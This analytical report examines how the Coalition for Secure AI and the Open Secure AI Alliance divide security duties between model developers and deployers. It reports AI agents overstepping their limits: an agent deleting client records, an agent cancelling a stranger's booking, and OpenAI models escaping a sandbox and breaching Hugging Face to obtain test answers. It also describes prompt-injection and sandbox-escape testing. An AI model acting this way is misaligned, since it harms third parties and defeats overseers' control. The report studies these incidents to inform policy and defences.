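Most of the coalition's specialist security vendors joined after the founders had settled the charter's exclusions. Among the 14 founders, only Chainguard and Wiz were specialists, although Cisco and some of the larger companies also sold security products. At least 12 of the 20 members added in September were specialists: Protect AI, Trend Micro and Zscaler in the premier tier, and nine companies in the general tier. If a commercial interest shaped the exclusions, it was more likely that of the founding developers and cloud providers, unless the vendors influenced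 the founders before joining.

The exclusions don't suit filter vendors especially well. A company whose software screens a model's outputs for leaked data could also sell it to block hateful text or malicious code, so a charter written to maximise filter sales would probably have included content safety.

### Dues, seats and votes

A Project Governing Board sets CoSAI's strategy and budget, defines the workstreams and approves official publications. A Technical Steering Committee plans and reviews the technical work. Under rules that CoSAI adopted in August 2024 and updated in October 2025, every premier or founding sponsor that wants a seat on the committee gets one (CoSAI, 2024).

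Premier sponsors pay $70,000 a year, according to CoSAI's *Join Us*. A general sponsor with at least 2,000 employees pays $31,500, one with 100 to 499 pays $12,500, and one with fewer than ten pays $2,600. Universities, non-profit trade associations and some government agencies pay $1,300.

| Participant | Yearly dues | Governing board | Steering committee | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
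| Premier sponsor | $70,000 | One vote | A seat by right | Open |
| Founding general sponsor | Up to $31,500 | One vote | A seat by right | Open |
| Later general sponsor | $1,300 to $31,500 | One vote | No seat by right | Open |
| Non-sponsor organisation invited by the board | None | One vote between all of them | A seat | Open |
| Individual contributor | None | No vote | No seat by right | Open |

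The higher fee therefore buys no extra votes on the board. OASIS Open gives both tiers the same say over which documents advance as OASIS standards and which go to bodies such as ISO. Premier sponsors get more publicity and, if the board agrees, may direct $20,000 of their dues to services they choose. As founders, Anthropic and OpenAI obtained the same formal rights as Google for less than half the price. HiddenLayer, a specialist that joined the general tier in September 2024, got a board vote but no automatic place on the committee.

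OASIS Open's *OASIS Membership Agreement* also requires a sponsor to sign a licence agreement covering its contributions before it can vote on the board, so some sponsors may not have a vote. If all 34 sponsors of September 2024 had signed, the board would have had 35 votes, including one reserved for the committee's representative. The 14 specialist vendors would have held 40 per cent of the votes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have held three votes, though several other sponsors also trained models. Frontier developers couldn't have outvoted everyone else, so a scope that served only them would have needed many companies with different interests to agree, or at least not object.

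CoSAI also makes decisions without formal votes. The committee's rules encourage "lazy consensus", under which a proposal passes if nobody objects. People who propose a major change should allow at least seven working days for comments. This favours companies that can pay someone to read every draft. A finished document, however, needs formal approval. The workstream's leads first secure agreement among contributors. The committee and the board then get five days to review the text before the committee votes. If a full majority of the committee approves, the board holds a call for consensus lasting three to five days.

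The co-chairs of CoSAI's board and committee all work for founding sponsors. CoSAI lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs of the board, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs of the committee. Rao and Srinivasan took up their posts in October 2024, as CoSAI announced in *J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic Elected* (2024). Frontier developers hold one chair on each body, which gives them more influence over agendas than their share of the votes would suggest. The other two chairs work for companies that sell security products among other things.

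CoSAI's *Onboarding information for new Workstream members* invites anyone who signs a contributor agreement to join the mailing lists, attend workstream meetings and propose changes to documents. A workstream leader doesn't have to work for a sponsor. An unpaid contributor can therefore write much of a paper, although sponsors decide almost alone whether CoSAI publishes it.

Non-sponsors joined the steering committee slowly. In March 2025 the board unanimously agreed to invite OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes software security guidance. Van der Veer (2025), in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, told OWASP's board that it would be the first non-sponsor on the committee, which had formed about five months earlier. The current rules require at least two non-sponsor seats and allow at most one for each of the four workstreams. The ten premier sponsors and eight founding general sponsors could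 fill 18 seats if all still took part. No legal entity may hold two seats, but as worded, the rule would not stop a parent company and a separately incorporated subsidiary, such as Google and Wiz, from holding one each.

### What a seat costs and might be worth

Ten premier sponsors bring in $700,000 a year at the listed rate. OASIS Open counted more than 40 partner organisations in February 2026, which leaves at least 30 or so others. If 30 of them paid the top general rate, they would add $945,000, but the actual figure must be much lower because many are small companies and some may not pay. CoSAI's income from dues is therefore probably well under $1.7 million. This money pays for administration, events, publicity and the management of intellectual property. It would not pay for many engineers, so the technical work depends on staff lent by their employers.

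Lending staff can easily cost a sponsor more than its dues. Suppose, for illustration, that a company gives CoSAI one board member and one committee member, each for a day a week, and that a senior employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads. Their time would cost the company $120,000 a year. Technical participation is free, but not everyone can equally afford the staff time. A university researcher can attend the same weekly meeting as a Google engineer, but may have nobody to pay for the hours.

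A vendor could quickly recoup the cost of a seat. Palo Alto's runtime and testing products bring in roughly $125,000 a year per customer, so one extra customer would bring in more revenue than a premier sponsorship costs. CoSAI openly advertises commercial benefits to sponsors, who may display their logos, take part in product showcases and "attract prospects" by promoting their uses of AI on CoSAI's website. However, the committee's rules ban solicitation in meetings and webinars.

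A frontier developer's possible gain is harder to estimate. If narrow guidance helped it avoid even a short delay to a major model, it would save far more than $70,000. But the dues are so low that paying them is almost no evidence of motive. A large company could justify them as publicity, or as a way to hear early what worries its customers' security teams. The staff time is a more serious commitment, and its value depends on what the staff do with it.

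### Why the scope stops where it does

All the explanations predicted a charter that left out most model behaviour, so the omission doesn't help to choose between them. The charter does contain some direct support for division of labour, because CoSAI wanted to work with other organisations "to avoid duplication and overlap of efforts". It named among them the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with academics and campaigners, and the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. All four also became founding sponsors of CoSAI, and they had little reason to set up a second organisation to do the same work.

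But the charter doesn't connect the founders' wish to avoid duplication with its exclusions. It never assigns hallucinations, bias or malware generation to another organisation, and it leaves the details of any collaboration to the working groups. Two of the other organisations it names, the Open Source Security Foundation and the Cloud Security Alliance, work on security, so some of the duplication the founders hoped to avoid was within that field.

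CoSAI's most visible coordination since then has also been with security organisations. In its review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) welcomed OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, to its steering committee. In April 2026 it helped to found MOSAIC, which coordinates AI security guidance. GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) names the other founding participants as OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the SANS Institute, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Neither list includes the Frontier Model Forum or the Partnership on AI. They may well work with CoSAI less publicly, but there is much better evidence that CoSAI shares out work among security organisations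 than that it leaves work on model behaviour to anyone else.

MOSAIC could make the division clearer. Its members plan to tell each other their scopes and planned work, and to agree on definitions of safety, security and risk. Shared definitions would help customers see what a security document omits, because CoSAI's sponsors have used these words loosely. At the launch, Anthropic's security chief hoped the coalition would "encourage safe AI development", and Microsoft's representative spoke of safety and security together. A customer who read only those statements could easily expect guidance on hallucinations or harmful instructions.

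The scope may be narrow for a more ordinary reason, which is that most of the founders' representatives worked in security. Of the 15 people whom OASIS Open quoted at the launch, nine had security in their job titles, including the chief information security officers of Anthropic, PayPal and Wiz. Companies usually give model behaviour to other teams, so the division of labour may have started inside the sponsors, before anyone thought about other consortia.

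Another reason is convenience for users. In a proposal to adapt a risk assessment to particular industries, contributors to CoSAI's governance workstream argued that many existing lists of AI risks are too broad, which makes more work for security teams trying to find the most critical problems. This is a fair argument for a separate security document, and it fits the customer-demand explanation. It is a weaker reason for a consortium with several workstreams to leave out a whole class of risk, since a separate workstream could have covered it without lengthening the security checklist.

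Self-interest remains a plausible explanation for the charter's exclusions because the founders chose them and they suit frontier developers. It would be hard to write useful guidance on hallucinations or malware generation without advising developers about training and release. A bank could have quoted that advice to its model supplier, but now has to find another source or write its own demands. However, the charter also includes risks that burden developers. They have to protect their weights from theft and their training data from tampering, and one workstream covers who trained a model and whether they did so in a "secure and auditable way". Founders who only wanted to push work onto customers would have had reason to leave those subjects out.

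Google's early work helped to set CoSAI's agenda. Before the launch, Google was already extending SLSA, a scheme for recording how software was built, to AI models, and that project became the basis of CoSAI's first workstream. The charter also uses Google's Secure AI Framework as an example of work that a member might contribute. This resembles the head start that Shrishak described for companies with a policy already written. Google's existing work happened to be on security, and none of this suggests that Google wanted to keep behavioural commitments out.

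### Changes since 2024

CoSAI doesn't appear to have published any amendment to the charter's scope, but it has changed how it describes the third workstream. The charter called it "AI Security and Privacy Governance". By September 2024 the name was "AI risk governance", and an older copy of CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* didn't limit the workstream's planned list of risks and controls to security. The later copy calls the workstream "AI Security Risk Governance" and the list "security-focused".

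CoSAI's newer wording seems more likely to be a return to the charter, which confined the workstream to security and privacy from the start, than a decision to shut out wider risks. A dispute over the broader name would be much stronger evidence for the argument from interest, especially if developers had opposed contributors who wanted to cover model behaviour.

Contributors can raise such a dispute by proposing a change to a workstream's scope to the steering committee, which sets the workstream's roadmap with the board. CoSAI's announcements don't report a proposal to drop the content-safety exclusions. If anyone has made one, it would appear in the workstreams' public mailing lists or in the minutes kept in the CoSAI committee's online repository. Without a recorded refusal, critics lack their best evidence, and CoSAI's defenders can't point to a proposal that members considered on its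 merits.

One planned output may cover model behaviour. Both copies of the mission page list "responsible scaling policies" among the third workstream's proposed deliverables, a phrase almost identical to the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. CoSAI doesn't define the term, and since the workstream's advice is for practitioners assessing their own AI products, it may mean only a plan for expanding the use of AI safely. None of the six publications in CoSAI's second-year review, nor the three it announced as coming soon, has such a policy in its title. If CoSAI published a policy on when developers should hold back a model, a security consortium with frontier developers among its sponsors would be writing behavioural commitments. Neither division of labour nor the argument from interest would give reason to expect that.

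## What the Coalition for Secure AI's publications ask of developers and of customers

Under CoSAI's publications, developers mostly have to test, document and protect their models, and customers have to restrict what the models can do in use. No rule in the main documents would make a developer hold back a model because of how it behaves.

### The Risk Map and rogue actions

In September 2025 Google gave CoSAI data from its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), including what is now the CoSAI Risk Map. CoSAI (2025) called the map a common language for weaknesses that ordinary software security often misses. CoSAI's *Secure AI Tooling* describes the components of an AI system, the risks to them, the controls that reduce those risks, and the roles, or "personas", of the people involved. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* lists fifteen risks and shows where each one can enter a system and where somebody could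 notice it. The last is "Rogue Actions", meaning things an agent does that its user didn't intend.

Google's version has only two roles. *Risks* defines a Model Creator as anyone who trains or develops models and a Model Consumer as anyone who uses them to build products. The accounting firm whose agent deleted its client records would be a consumer if it had built the agent on a model it bought. A frontier developer that builds an agent on its own model has both roles.

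Google's *Controls* links four controls specifically to Rogue Actions and several general controls to every risk. The table applies those four controls and two of the general ones to the firm's agent.

| Control | What it would mean for the invoice agent | Who can implement it |
|---|---|---|
| Output validation | Software checks each command before it reaches the drive | Creators and consumers |
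| User approval | A person confirms any action that alters the firm's data | Consumers |
| Agent permissions | The agent gets only the tools and rights its task needs | Consumers |
| Agent observability | Logs record its actions, tool use and reasoning | Consumers |
| Red teaming (general) | Staff attack the system to find weaknesses | Creators and consumers |
| Product governance (general) | Staff check the model and product against security and privacy requirements | Creators and consumers |

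Consumers alone are responsible for three of the four specific controls. Google assigns another control, adversarial training and testing, to both roles. This control changes the model itself, but Google links it to prompt injection and four other risks, not to Rogue Actions. That partly makes sense, because Google defines the control as making models robust to hostile inputs, and nobody attacked the invoice agent. But as a result, the page lists no control for developers to train their models to take fewer destructive actions of their own accord.

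The rest of the page is more balanced. Of its 24 controls, Google assigns three to creators alone (including removing poisoned training data), six to consumers alone and fifteen to both, although four of those fifteen apply to consumers only if they store models. In general, Google assigns each control to whoever has access to the component, as the explanation from mature security practice would predict.

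Product governance comes closest to a condition on release, since a developer could refuse to ship a model that failed the check. But the check covers "established" security and privacy requirements, and Google doesn't specify any. A developer with no requirement about deletion could pass its own check and release a model that often deletes files.

CoSAI has since replaced the two roles with eight. Adversarial training is now assigned to model providers and application developers, and it still isn't linked to Rogue Actions. The old Model Consumer role has been split among several parties, including the agentic platform provider, which supplies the software that agents run on. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) gives this provider primary responsibility for safety controls on an agent's use of tools and gives the application developer a supporting responsibility. The model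 provider's list of responsibilities doesn't mention tool use. Google's allocation is therefore mostly unchanged, except that some of the customer's responsibility has moved to the platform provider. A frontier developer has this duty only if it also sells an agent platform, as OpenAI does.

### What a model provider answers for

CoSAI's governing board approved the Shared Responsibility Framework on 26 May 2026. It is meant to settle who is accountable for each part of an AI system, so that suppliers and customers don't blame each other after an incident. It divides a system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and states that every component should have exactly one accountable party.

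Model providers have to design and train models securely and responsibly, validate their security, safety and performance, publish documentation called model cards, and disclose vulnerabilities. An appendix adds twelve detailed duties, including verifying the sources of training data, red-teaming the model and documenting its capabilities. It also lists the minimum evidence a customer should require from a model provider: model cards, training data documents, bias evaluations, red-team results and an inventory of software components.

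Some of these duties go beyond CoSAI's scope. A statement at the end of the framework excludes bias detection, content safety and "safety" in general from the project, a broader set of exclusions than the charter's. Yet the framework makes model providers responsible for bias testing, safety validation and content filtering. It seems hard to write about responsibility for AI systems without covering some model behaviour.

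The framework divides accountability between customers and other parties. Its detailed tables name an accountable party for 17 components. The organisation that uses the system is accountable for seven, the application developer for four, the model provider for four, the cloud provider for one and the supplier of an AI service for one. This is a rough measure, because the count gives equal weight to writing a staff policy and securing a model, and it leaves out the appendix's twelve duties for model providers.

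CoSAI's worked example is a chatbot that follows a prompt injection and reveals personal data from a connected database. The application developer is accountable for the input checks and data limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed it is accountable for classifying the data properly, and the cloud provider for isolating its customers from each other. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. According to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*, earlier frameworks consistently overlooked the model provider's responsibilities.

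That counts against the argument from interest, which implied that deployers would carry the duties even for faults only a developer can fix. But much depends on what accountability requires. Suppose a model obeys hidden instructions in 20 of 100 tests, and its developer publishes the result in the model card. The developer has supplied the evidence, and the customer must decide whether to use the model and what filters to add. Under a behavioural commitment, the developer might have promised not to release any model that failed more than five of the tests, but CoSAI sets no pass mark of this kind.

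The framework also sets no penalty for failures. CoSAI leaves the consequences to law, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to cover them in agreements with their vendors. A bank with enough bargaining power could therefore write a limit on failures into its contract and cite the framework in support, but a small accounting firm probably couldn't.

CoSAI could have gone further within a security-style framework. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) proposes four layers and explicitly makes model companies responsible for "model behavior" and "safety alignment", as well as for training data and vulnerabilities. CoSAI instead refers to safety validation and assigns agents' behaviour to other parties. Under the Security Boulevard proposal, model companies would also have to produce something like a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor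 assesses how well a company's controls worked over a period. This proposal doesn't set a release threshold either.

### Who answers for an agent

CoSAI ranks agents by autonomy, from L0, where the software only provides information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several domains that people review afterwards. At L0 and L1 the user or the user's organisation is mainly accountable for what the agent does. At L2 and L3 accountability moves to the application developer, and at L4 and L5 the developer shares it with the agentic platform provider. CoSAI doesn't list the model provider at any level.

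The invoice agent would probably be L3, acting within set limits while somebody supervises. If the firm had built the agent itself, it would be the application developer and so accountable for enforcing those limits. If it had bought a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude, the seller would be accountable for the technical side at every layer. A frontier developer can therefore take on most of the duties under CoSAI's scheme by selling an application.

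The scheme is least clear for the most autonomous agents. It shares accountability at L4 and L5, which conflicts with its rule that one party is accountable. It is also inconsistent about the safety controls on tools. The list of roles gives the platform provider primary responsibility for them, but the table on application safety systems gives it only a supporting part. A customer trying to recover its losses after a deletion could again find its suppliers arguing over who is responsible.

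CoSAI's framework does include conditions for stopping an AI system. In its example of human intervention, a safety violation leads to an immediate halt, within about ten seconds, authorised by an incident commander. "Existential risk", which the framework doesn't define, leads to an emergency shutdown authorised by the head of security or another executive. Organisations running agents at L4 or L5 should also test their kill switches every month or after each deployment. These measures apply to agents that are already running and don't prevent the developer from selling the same model to other customers.

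The framework's credits offer little evidence that frontier developers drafted it for their own benefit. The three joint lead authors gave personal or small-company email addresses. A Meta employee contributed, and the reviewers included people from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta. Reviewers can weaken a draft without writing any of it, but to show that this happened, a critic would need to find an earlier version with stricter duties and a comment that led to those duties being removed.

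### Protocols, identity and incidents

Much of CoSAI's work in 2026 concerns the connections between agents and other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to outside tools and databases, and Anthropic developed it with an open-source community, according to CIO Influence. CoSAI's board approved its paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) on 8 January. CoSAI's *Securing the AI Agent Revolution* counts nearly forty threats in twelve categories, while the AI Alliance counts 34 and attributes seven of them to the protocol's architecture and design.

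CoSAI published a list of dangers in a protocol that Anthropic created, even though Anthropic's Srinivasan co-chairs the coalition's steering committee. A company that used CoSAI only to protect itself would have had reason to keep these dangers off the agenda. But making a protocol more secure doesn't delay a model, and it may bring more customers to both the protocol and the model.

According to OASIS Open, the paper is for security professionals and developers, meaning here the programmers who build agents with the protocol. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), in a post based on a conference talk, describe the main remedies in CoSAI's work on MCP and identity. Organisations should treat an agent as a user in its own right, with short-lived credentials, regular access reviews and only the rights it needs for each tool. Whoever builds or runs the agent would have to do most of this.

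CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) develops this approach. *Who's Minding the Agent?*, which introduced the paper, describes a customer-support agent that starts combining records from several systems and produces sensitive insights nobody anticipated. CoSAI attributes such failures to access systems designed for human users. That is a reasonable diagnosis in a paper about access, but a developer might also have prevented the failure by training the model to recognise that it shouldn't combine the records. *After RSAC 2026* adds that a company should be able to trace every request from the user or agent that started it, through any servers in between, to the tool that acted. Such a record would help show which party's control had failed.

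CoSAI's work on the supply chain places more responsibility on model developers. In September 2025 the coalition released a specification for signing models, so that customers can check that nobody has altered a file since its publisher signed it. Srinivasan and Rao report that only NVIDIA's catalogue and IBM's Granite models carried these signatures by April 2026, although other sponsors also publish downloadable models. Sponsors had therefore been slow to adopt even a modest duty that their own coalition recommended. Srinivasan and Rao acknowledge that a signature proves only that a file is unaltered, since a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model, and they also recommend behavioural testing. They don't explain what should happen to a model that fails those tests.

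The coalition's guidance is blunter about coding assistants, several of which come from frontier developers. It advises customers to ask suppliers for records of what a tool read, wrote and was permitted to do, and for settings that nobody can change with plain-language instructions. Srinivasan and Rao call a "black box with write access to your codebase" unacceptable. These demands would require engineering time from developers and restrict how they design products, but not how they train or release models.

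CoSAI's *Security Guidance* lists an incident response framework dated October 2025. Incident response starts after something has gone wrong in a running system, so guidance on it is unlikely to limit model releases, although a developer could apply lessons from one incident when deciding whether to release its next model. Under the later responsibility framework, organisations that use AI maintain response plans, platform providers notify them of incidents, and model providers disclose vulnerabilities.

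### Agents as insider threats

In an August post, CoSAI (2026) argued that companies should treat an agent as an insider threat, like an employee with access to secrets and code. The post applies the term both to an agent that an attacker controls and to a well-meaning agent that works around a restriction to finish its task. It thus treats unintended actions as a security problem even when there is no attacker, a question CoSAI's charter had left open.

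One of CoSAI's examples is an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that was booking a gym class. The gym's software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent cancelled a stranger's without being told to. CoSAI's remedy is to narrow the agent's authority so that it can cancel only its own user's bookings. A sandbox would not have helped, because the agent had not escaped from anything.

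The post attributes such behaviour to developers deliberately building models to keep pursuing a goal. On this account, an agent crosses a boundary because the boundary is in the way of its task, not because it means harm. CoSAI concludes that whoever runs an agent must contain it. The same explanation could instead support asking developers to build less persistent models, or at least to measure how often persistence leads to harm.

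In a reported test of nine frontier models against a strengthened sandbox, newer models tried the standard attacks more thoroughly but missed an escape route that some others had found. CoSAI thinks this is consistent with safety training having suppressed some kinds of behaviour. But it calls such training a "soft control", because its strength varies between developers and versions, and anyone who can retrain a model may be able to remove it. Models that people can download and modify may never have had it. A company choosing its own defences is right not to rely on safety training, since it has no means of checking it. The same test would also support asking developers to do more of this training, because it seems to have had some effect.

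CoSAI also requires staff to confirm, before an agent runs, that the sandbox blocks network access and protects files as intended. A failure would stop that run, but the check does not assess whether the model should be on sale.

Developers also run agents, and the post is critical of them. Anthropic found that its models had attacked outside systems only when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. CoSAI points out that the laboratories with the most capable models have planned but not yet adopted several of the controls it recommends. Although the post doesn't say so, a developer that took this seriously might have to delay its own tests until it could contain the model, which could in turn delay a release.

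| Publication | Duties on developers | Duties on deployers | Condition that would stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Map, Google's version | Protect training data and weights; red-team models | Limit permissions, approve actions, keep logs | None specified beyond a company's own security and privacy requirements |
| Shared Responsibility Framework | Validate and document models; disclose weaknesses | Classify data, set agents' limits, test kill switches | None |
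| Srinivasan and Rao's account of CoSAI's guidance | Sign models; show what tools read and change | Review agents' access, shorten credentials, verify model files | None |
| Insider-threat post | Contain agents during their own tests | Isolate agents, narrow their authority, check the sandbox | None; a failed check stops one run |

### How closely the controls match members' products

Project CodeGuard, which Cisco donated to CoSAI, is a poor example of guidance that sells a member's product, because customers can use its rules without buying anything from Cisco. CoSAI describes it as an open-source framework that brings secure practices into the work of AI coding agents, whichever model they use. A new CoSAI group plans to have AI reviewers apply CodeGuard's rules to code. Cisco may still gain goodwill, or some influence over how companies define secure code.

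Identity controls and gateways match existing products more closely. Another CoSAI group is designing systems in which every request from an agent to a tool passes through a gateway that can block it. Srinivasan and Rao call these gateways "mandatory choke points" and the only architectural answer to add-ons that bypass MCP. A customer who accepts this could build a gateway, but most would find it easier to buy one, and several of CoSAI's sponsors already sell products that control access or inspect traffic. Srinivasan and Rao also suggest that customers ask security vendors whether their monitoring software can learn an agent's normal behaviour and, if it can't, raise the matter at the next vendor review. This gives vendors a clear reason to add the feature.

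At least one vendor has used a CoSAI paper in its marketing. Adversa AI's *Model context protocol (MCP) risks* (2026) says the company contributed to the MCP paper and calls it a necessary read, then offers Adversa's testing platform as a way to simulate the attacks the paper describes. Adversa was not among the sponsors named in 2024, so it may have gained this publicity without paying dues. The responsibility framework promises vendors "Faster sales cycles", which would also benefit frontier developers that sell to large companies.

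This is good evidence that members and contributors gain from the guidance. It is less clear that the gain shaped the guidance. The argument from interest also implied that free alternatives would be missing, but the insider-threat post recommends several free sandboxing tools, including one from NVIDIA. For temporary passwords, the post suggests Vault "or equivalent". IBM owns the company behind Vault, but the wording lets customers choose another product.

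### Three replies from CoSAI's side

CoSAI's supporters can say that its papers are free and favour no vendor. Free guidance is particularly useful to small deployers, who can't pay consultants to work out the same controls. But a free paper can still recommend an expensive product, and if ten companies sell gateways, each can support guidance that recommends gateways without naming a brand. The supporters' reply is therefore a much better answer to the charge that CoSAI promotes particular members' products than to the charge that it prefers controls to behavioural commitments.

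They can also say that deployers control permissions. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet usually can't see an accounting firm's shared drive, let alone decide which folders an agent may delete. Deployers are also sometimes legally liable. The responsibility framework cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. Deployers therefore need advice they can act on, which justifies most of the duties CoSAI gives them. It doesn't explain why CoSAI sets no limit on the part that developers control. CoSAI already holds developers accountable for a model's susceptibility to prompt injection, so it could have added a maximum failure rate without weakening its advice to customers.

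The most persuasive reply is that containment limits harm whatever its cause. Tight permissions would have protected the client records whether the agent had misread its instructions, obeyed an attacker or pursued a goal of its own. CoSAI's account of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, supports this from the victim's side. A permanent database password and a reusable network key made the damage worse, and replacing them would not have required understanding the models' motives.

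Containment works less well when an agent must be allowed to take the kind of action that could cause harm. If a firm wants its agent to delete duplicate invoices, for example, no simple rule would separate good deletions from bad ones. CoSAI calls for finer limits and more supervision in such cases, and for the most autonomous agents it also expects continuous monitoring and an attack exercise at least every quarter. A large bank can probably manage this, but an accounting firm with a dozen staff probably can't, and it would depend much more on how the developer had trained the model.

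## Shared tools and policy demands of the Open Secure AI Alliance

CoSAI's sponsors include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none of the three helped found the Open Secure AI Alliance. The chip maker NVIDIA announced the alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. In its founding statement, the alliance treats safety as mostly a matter of the software around a model, as much of CoSAI's guidance does, and asks governments not to put blanket restrictions on open models. Because the largest developers did not found it, the alliance helps show whether other companies have their own reasons to prefer controls.

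### Members and governance

Press reports differ on the number of founders. The Indian Express' *What is Open Secure AI Alliance?* counted more than 35 partners, Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* nearly 40, and Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* more than 40. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) gave roughly two dozen. The first two counts are consistent and date from the launch, so the number is most likely between 36 and 39. Linuxiac may have included a few early additions, and SiliconANGLE's figure, published a week later, seems too low.

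NVIDIA's launch page can't settle the matter because the company kept adding names to it. By late October, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* listed 122 "inaugural partners", including Amazon and Visa, which had joined only on 4 August. NVIDIA was already claiming more than 120 members by 4 August. The list also omits GitLab, which sells software development tools and joined on 19 October.

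Security vendors such as CrowdStrike, Okta and Palo Alto Networks make up a large part of the membership. Capital One, Uber and Visa also belong, although they mainly use security tools rather than sell them. Several members train general-purpose models, including Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Snyk and Zscaler are also members of CoSAI. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members. However, Google's subsidiary Wiz is a member and has contributed a tool.

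NVIDIA ran the alliance for about five weeks. On 2 September it handed responsibility to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects and was a founding partner of the alliance, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation promised neutral governance across vendors and industries.

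The alliance doesn't appear to have published a charter, voting rules or the terms of its hosting agreement. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, has an enrolment link but doesn't explain who approves documents. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that the foundation was vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants, and that there were some companies and organisations "you may not want" in the group. He didn't say how the foundation would choose. CoSAI publishes its fees and allocates board votes under written rules, so outsiders can check its claim to neutrality much more easily.

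### What the founders want from governments

The founding statement says that "Real AI safety and security depend on the full agent stack". The stack includes identity checks, permissions, logs, evaluation and the harness, which is the software that lets a model see information and use tools. The sentence contrasts this stack with "whether model weights are open or closed", so its claim is about access to weights, and somebody who thinks training matters a great deal could agree with it.

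The alliance goes a little further on its website, where it complains that much of the discussion of AI safety has focused on the model alone. But it also lists "alignment mechanisms", which usually means methods of making a model pursue intended goals, among the parts members should be able to inspect and test. The alliance has therefore not excluded model behaviour in the way CoSAI's charter excludes content safety.

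NVIDIA and its partners asked policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". They warned that blanket restrictions on open frontier systems would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. They also wanted companies and governments to pay for shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a threat the alliance's members had in mind. Many of these companies had signed a July letter defending open weights. Red Hat, an open-source software company and alliance member, attributes the letter to Microsoft. The Indian Express counted 25 signatories to the letter when the alliance launched, and Tech.eu later reported more than 200, so most probably signed after the first version appeared.

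NVIDIA's staff have given two reasons for forming the alliance. Mboizi (2026) reports in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* that Jensen Huang, the chief executive, described how an open model had helped Hugging Face during the July attack and said, "That's why we created the Open Secure AI Alliance". Weatherford, an NVIDIA policy official, pointed to talk of new laws in the White House and the legislature and said that NVIDIA wanted "to get ahead of the conversation". Both reasons can be true, but a policy official's description of the alliance as a response to possible regulation is better evidence of motive than a membership list.

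A developer can oppose a blanket restriction and still support behavioural safety commitments. A ban on open frontier models would cover well-behaved and dangerous models alike, whereas a commitment would hold back only a model that failed a test. The founders accept "rigorous evaluation" and rules against malicious misuse, but propose no consequence for a model that does badly in an evaluation. CoSAI's guidance has the same gap.

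NVIDIA gains from open models because every company that runs one on its own machines needs chips. Restricting open models wouldn't necessarily reduce NVIDIA's total sales, since closed providers buy chips too, but it could leave the company dependent on a few very large customers, some of which design chips themselves. NVIDIA also publishes open models, including the Nemotron family, and a broad restriction could cover those.

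A ban could end a line of business for Mistral and other open-weight developers. These developers also have a particular reason to prefer controls outside the model, such as permissions and logs, which shift the work to whoever runs the model. Once a developer has published its weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. It is therefore much harder for an open-weight developer to keep a promise about how its model will behave after release than for a company that serves a model from its own computers.

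Security vendors profit when customers use a variety of models. A bank that runs three open models on its own servers can't leave safeguards to a model provider, so it needs to buy more security products. Palo Alto Networks' chief executive had already named the spread of open-weight models as a source of demand. But vendors can also protect closed models, so a restriction on open models would hurt them less than it would hurt Mistral.

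### The case from the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July when they escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get test answers. According to NVIDIA, when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with AI, closed tools blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own infrastructure, where it analysed more than 17,000 actions from the intrusion and helped contain the attack.

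Hugging Face's response to its breach is a good argument for letting defenders have open models. No outside company could block Hugging Face's questions, and it didn't have to send sensitive records to a supplier during the breach. Red Hat adds that proprietary models, which customers are told to trust, caused the trouble, while open-weight models helped resolve it.

Closed developers could fix part of the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted service. IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* notes that NVIDIA, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation already take part in Project Glasswing, which tests Anthropic's Mythos model for defensive work. Such programmes help their members, but a small company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply.

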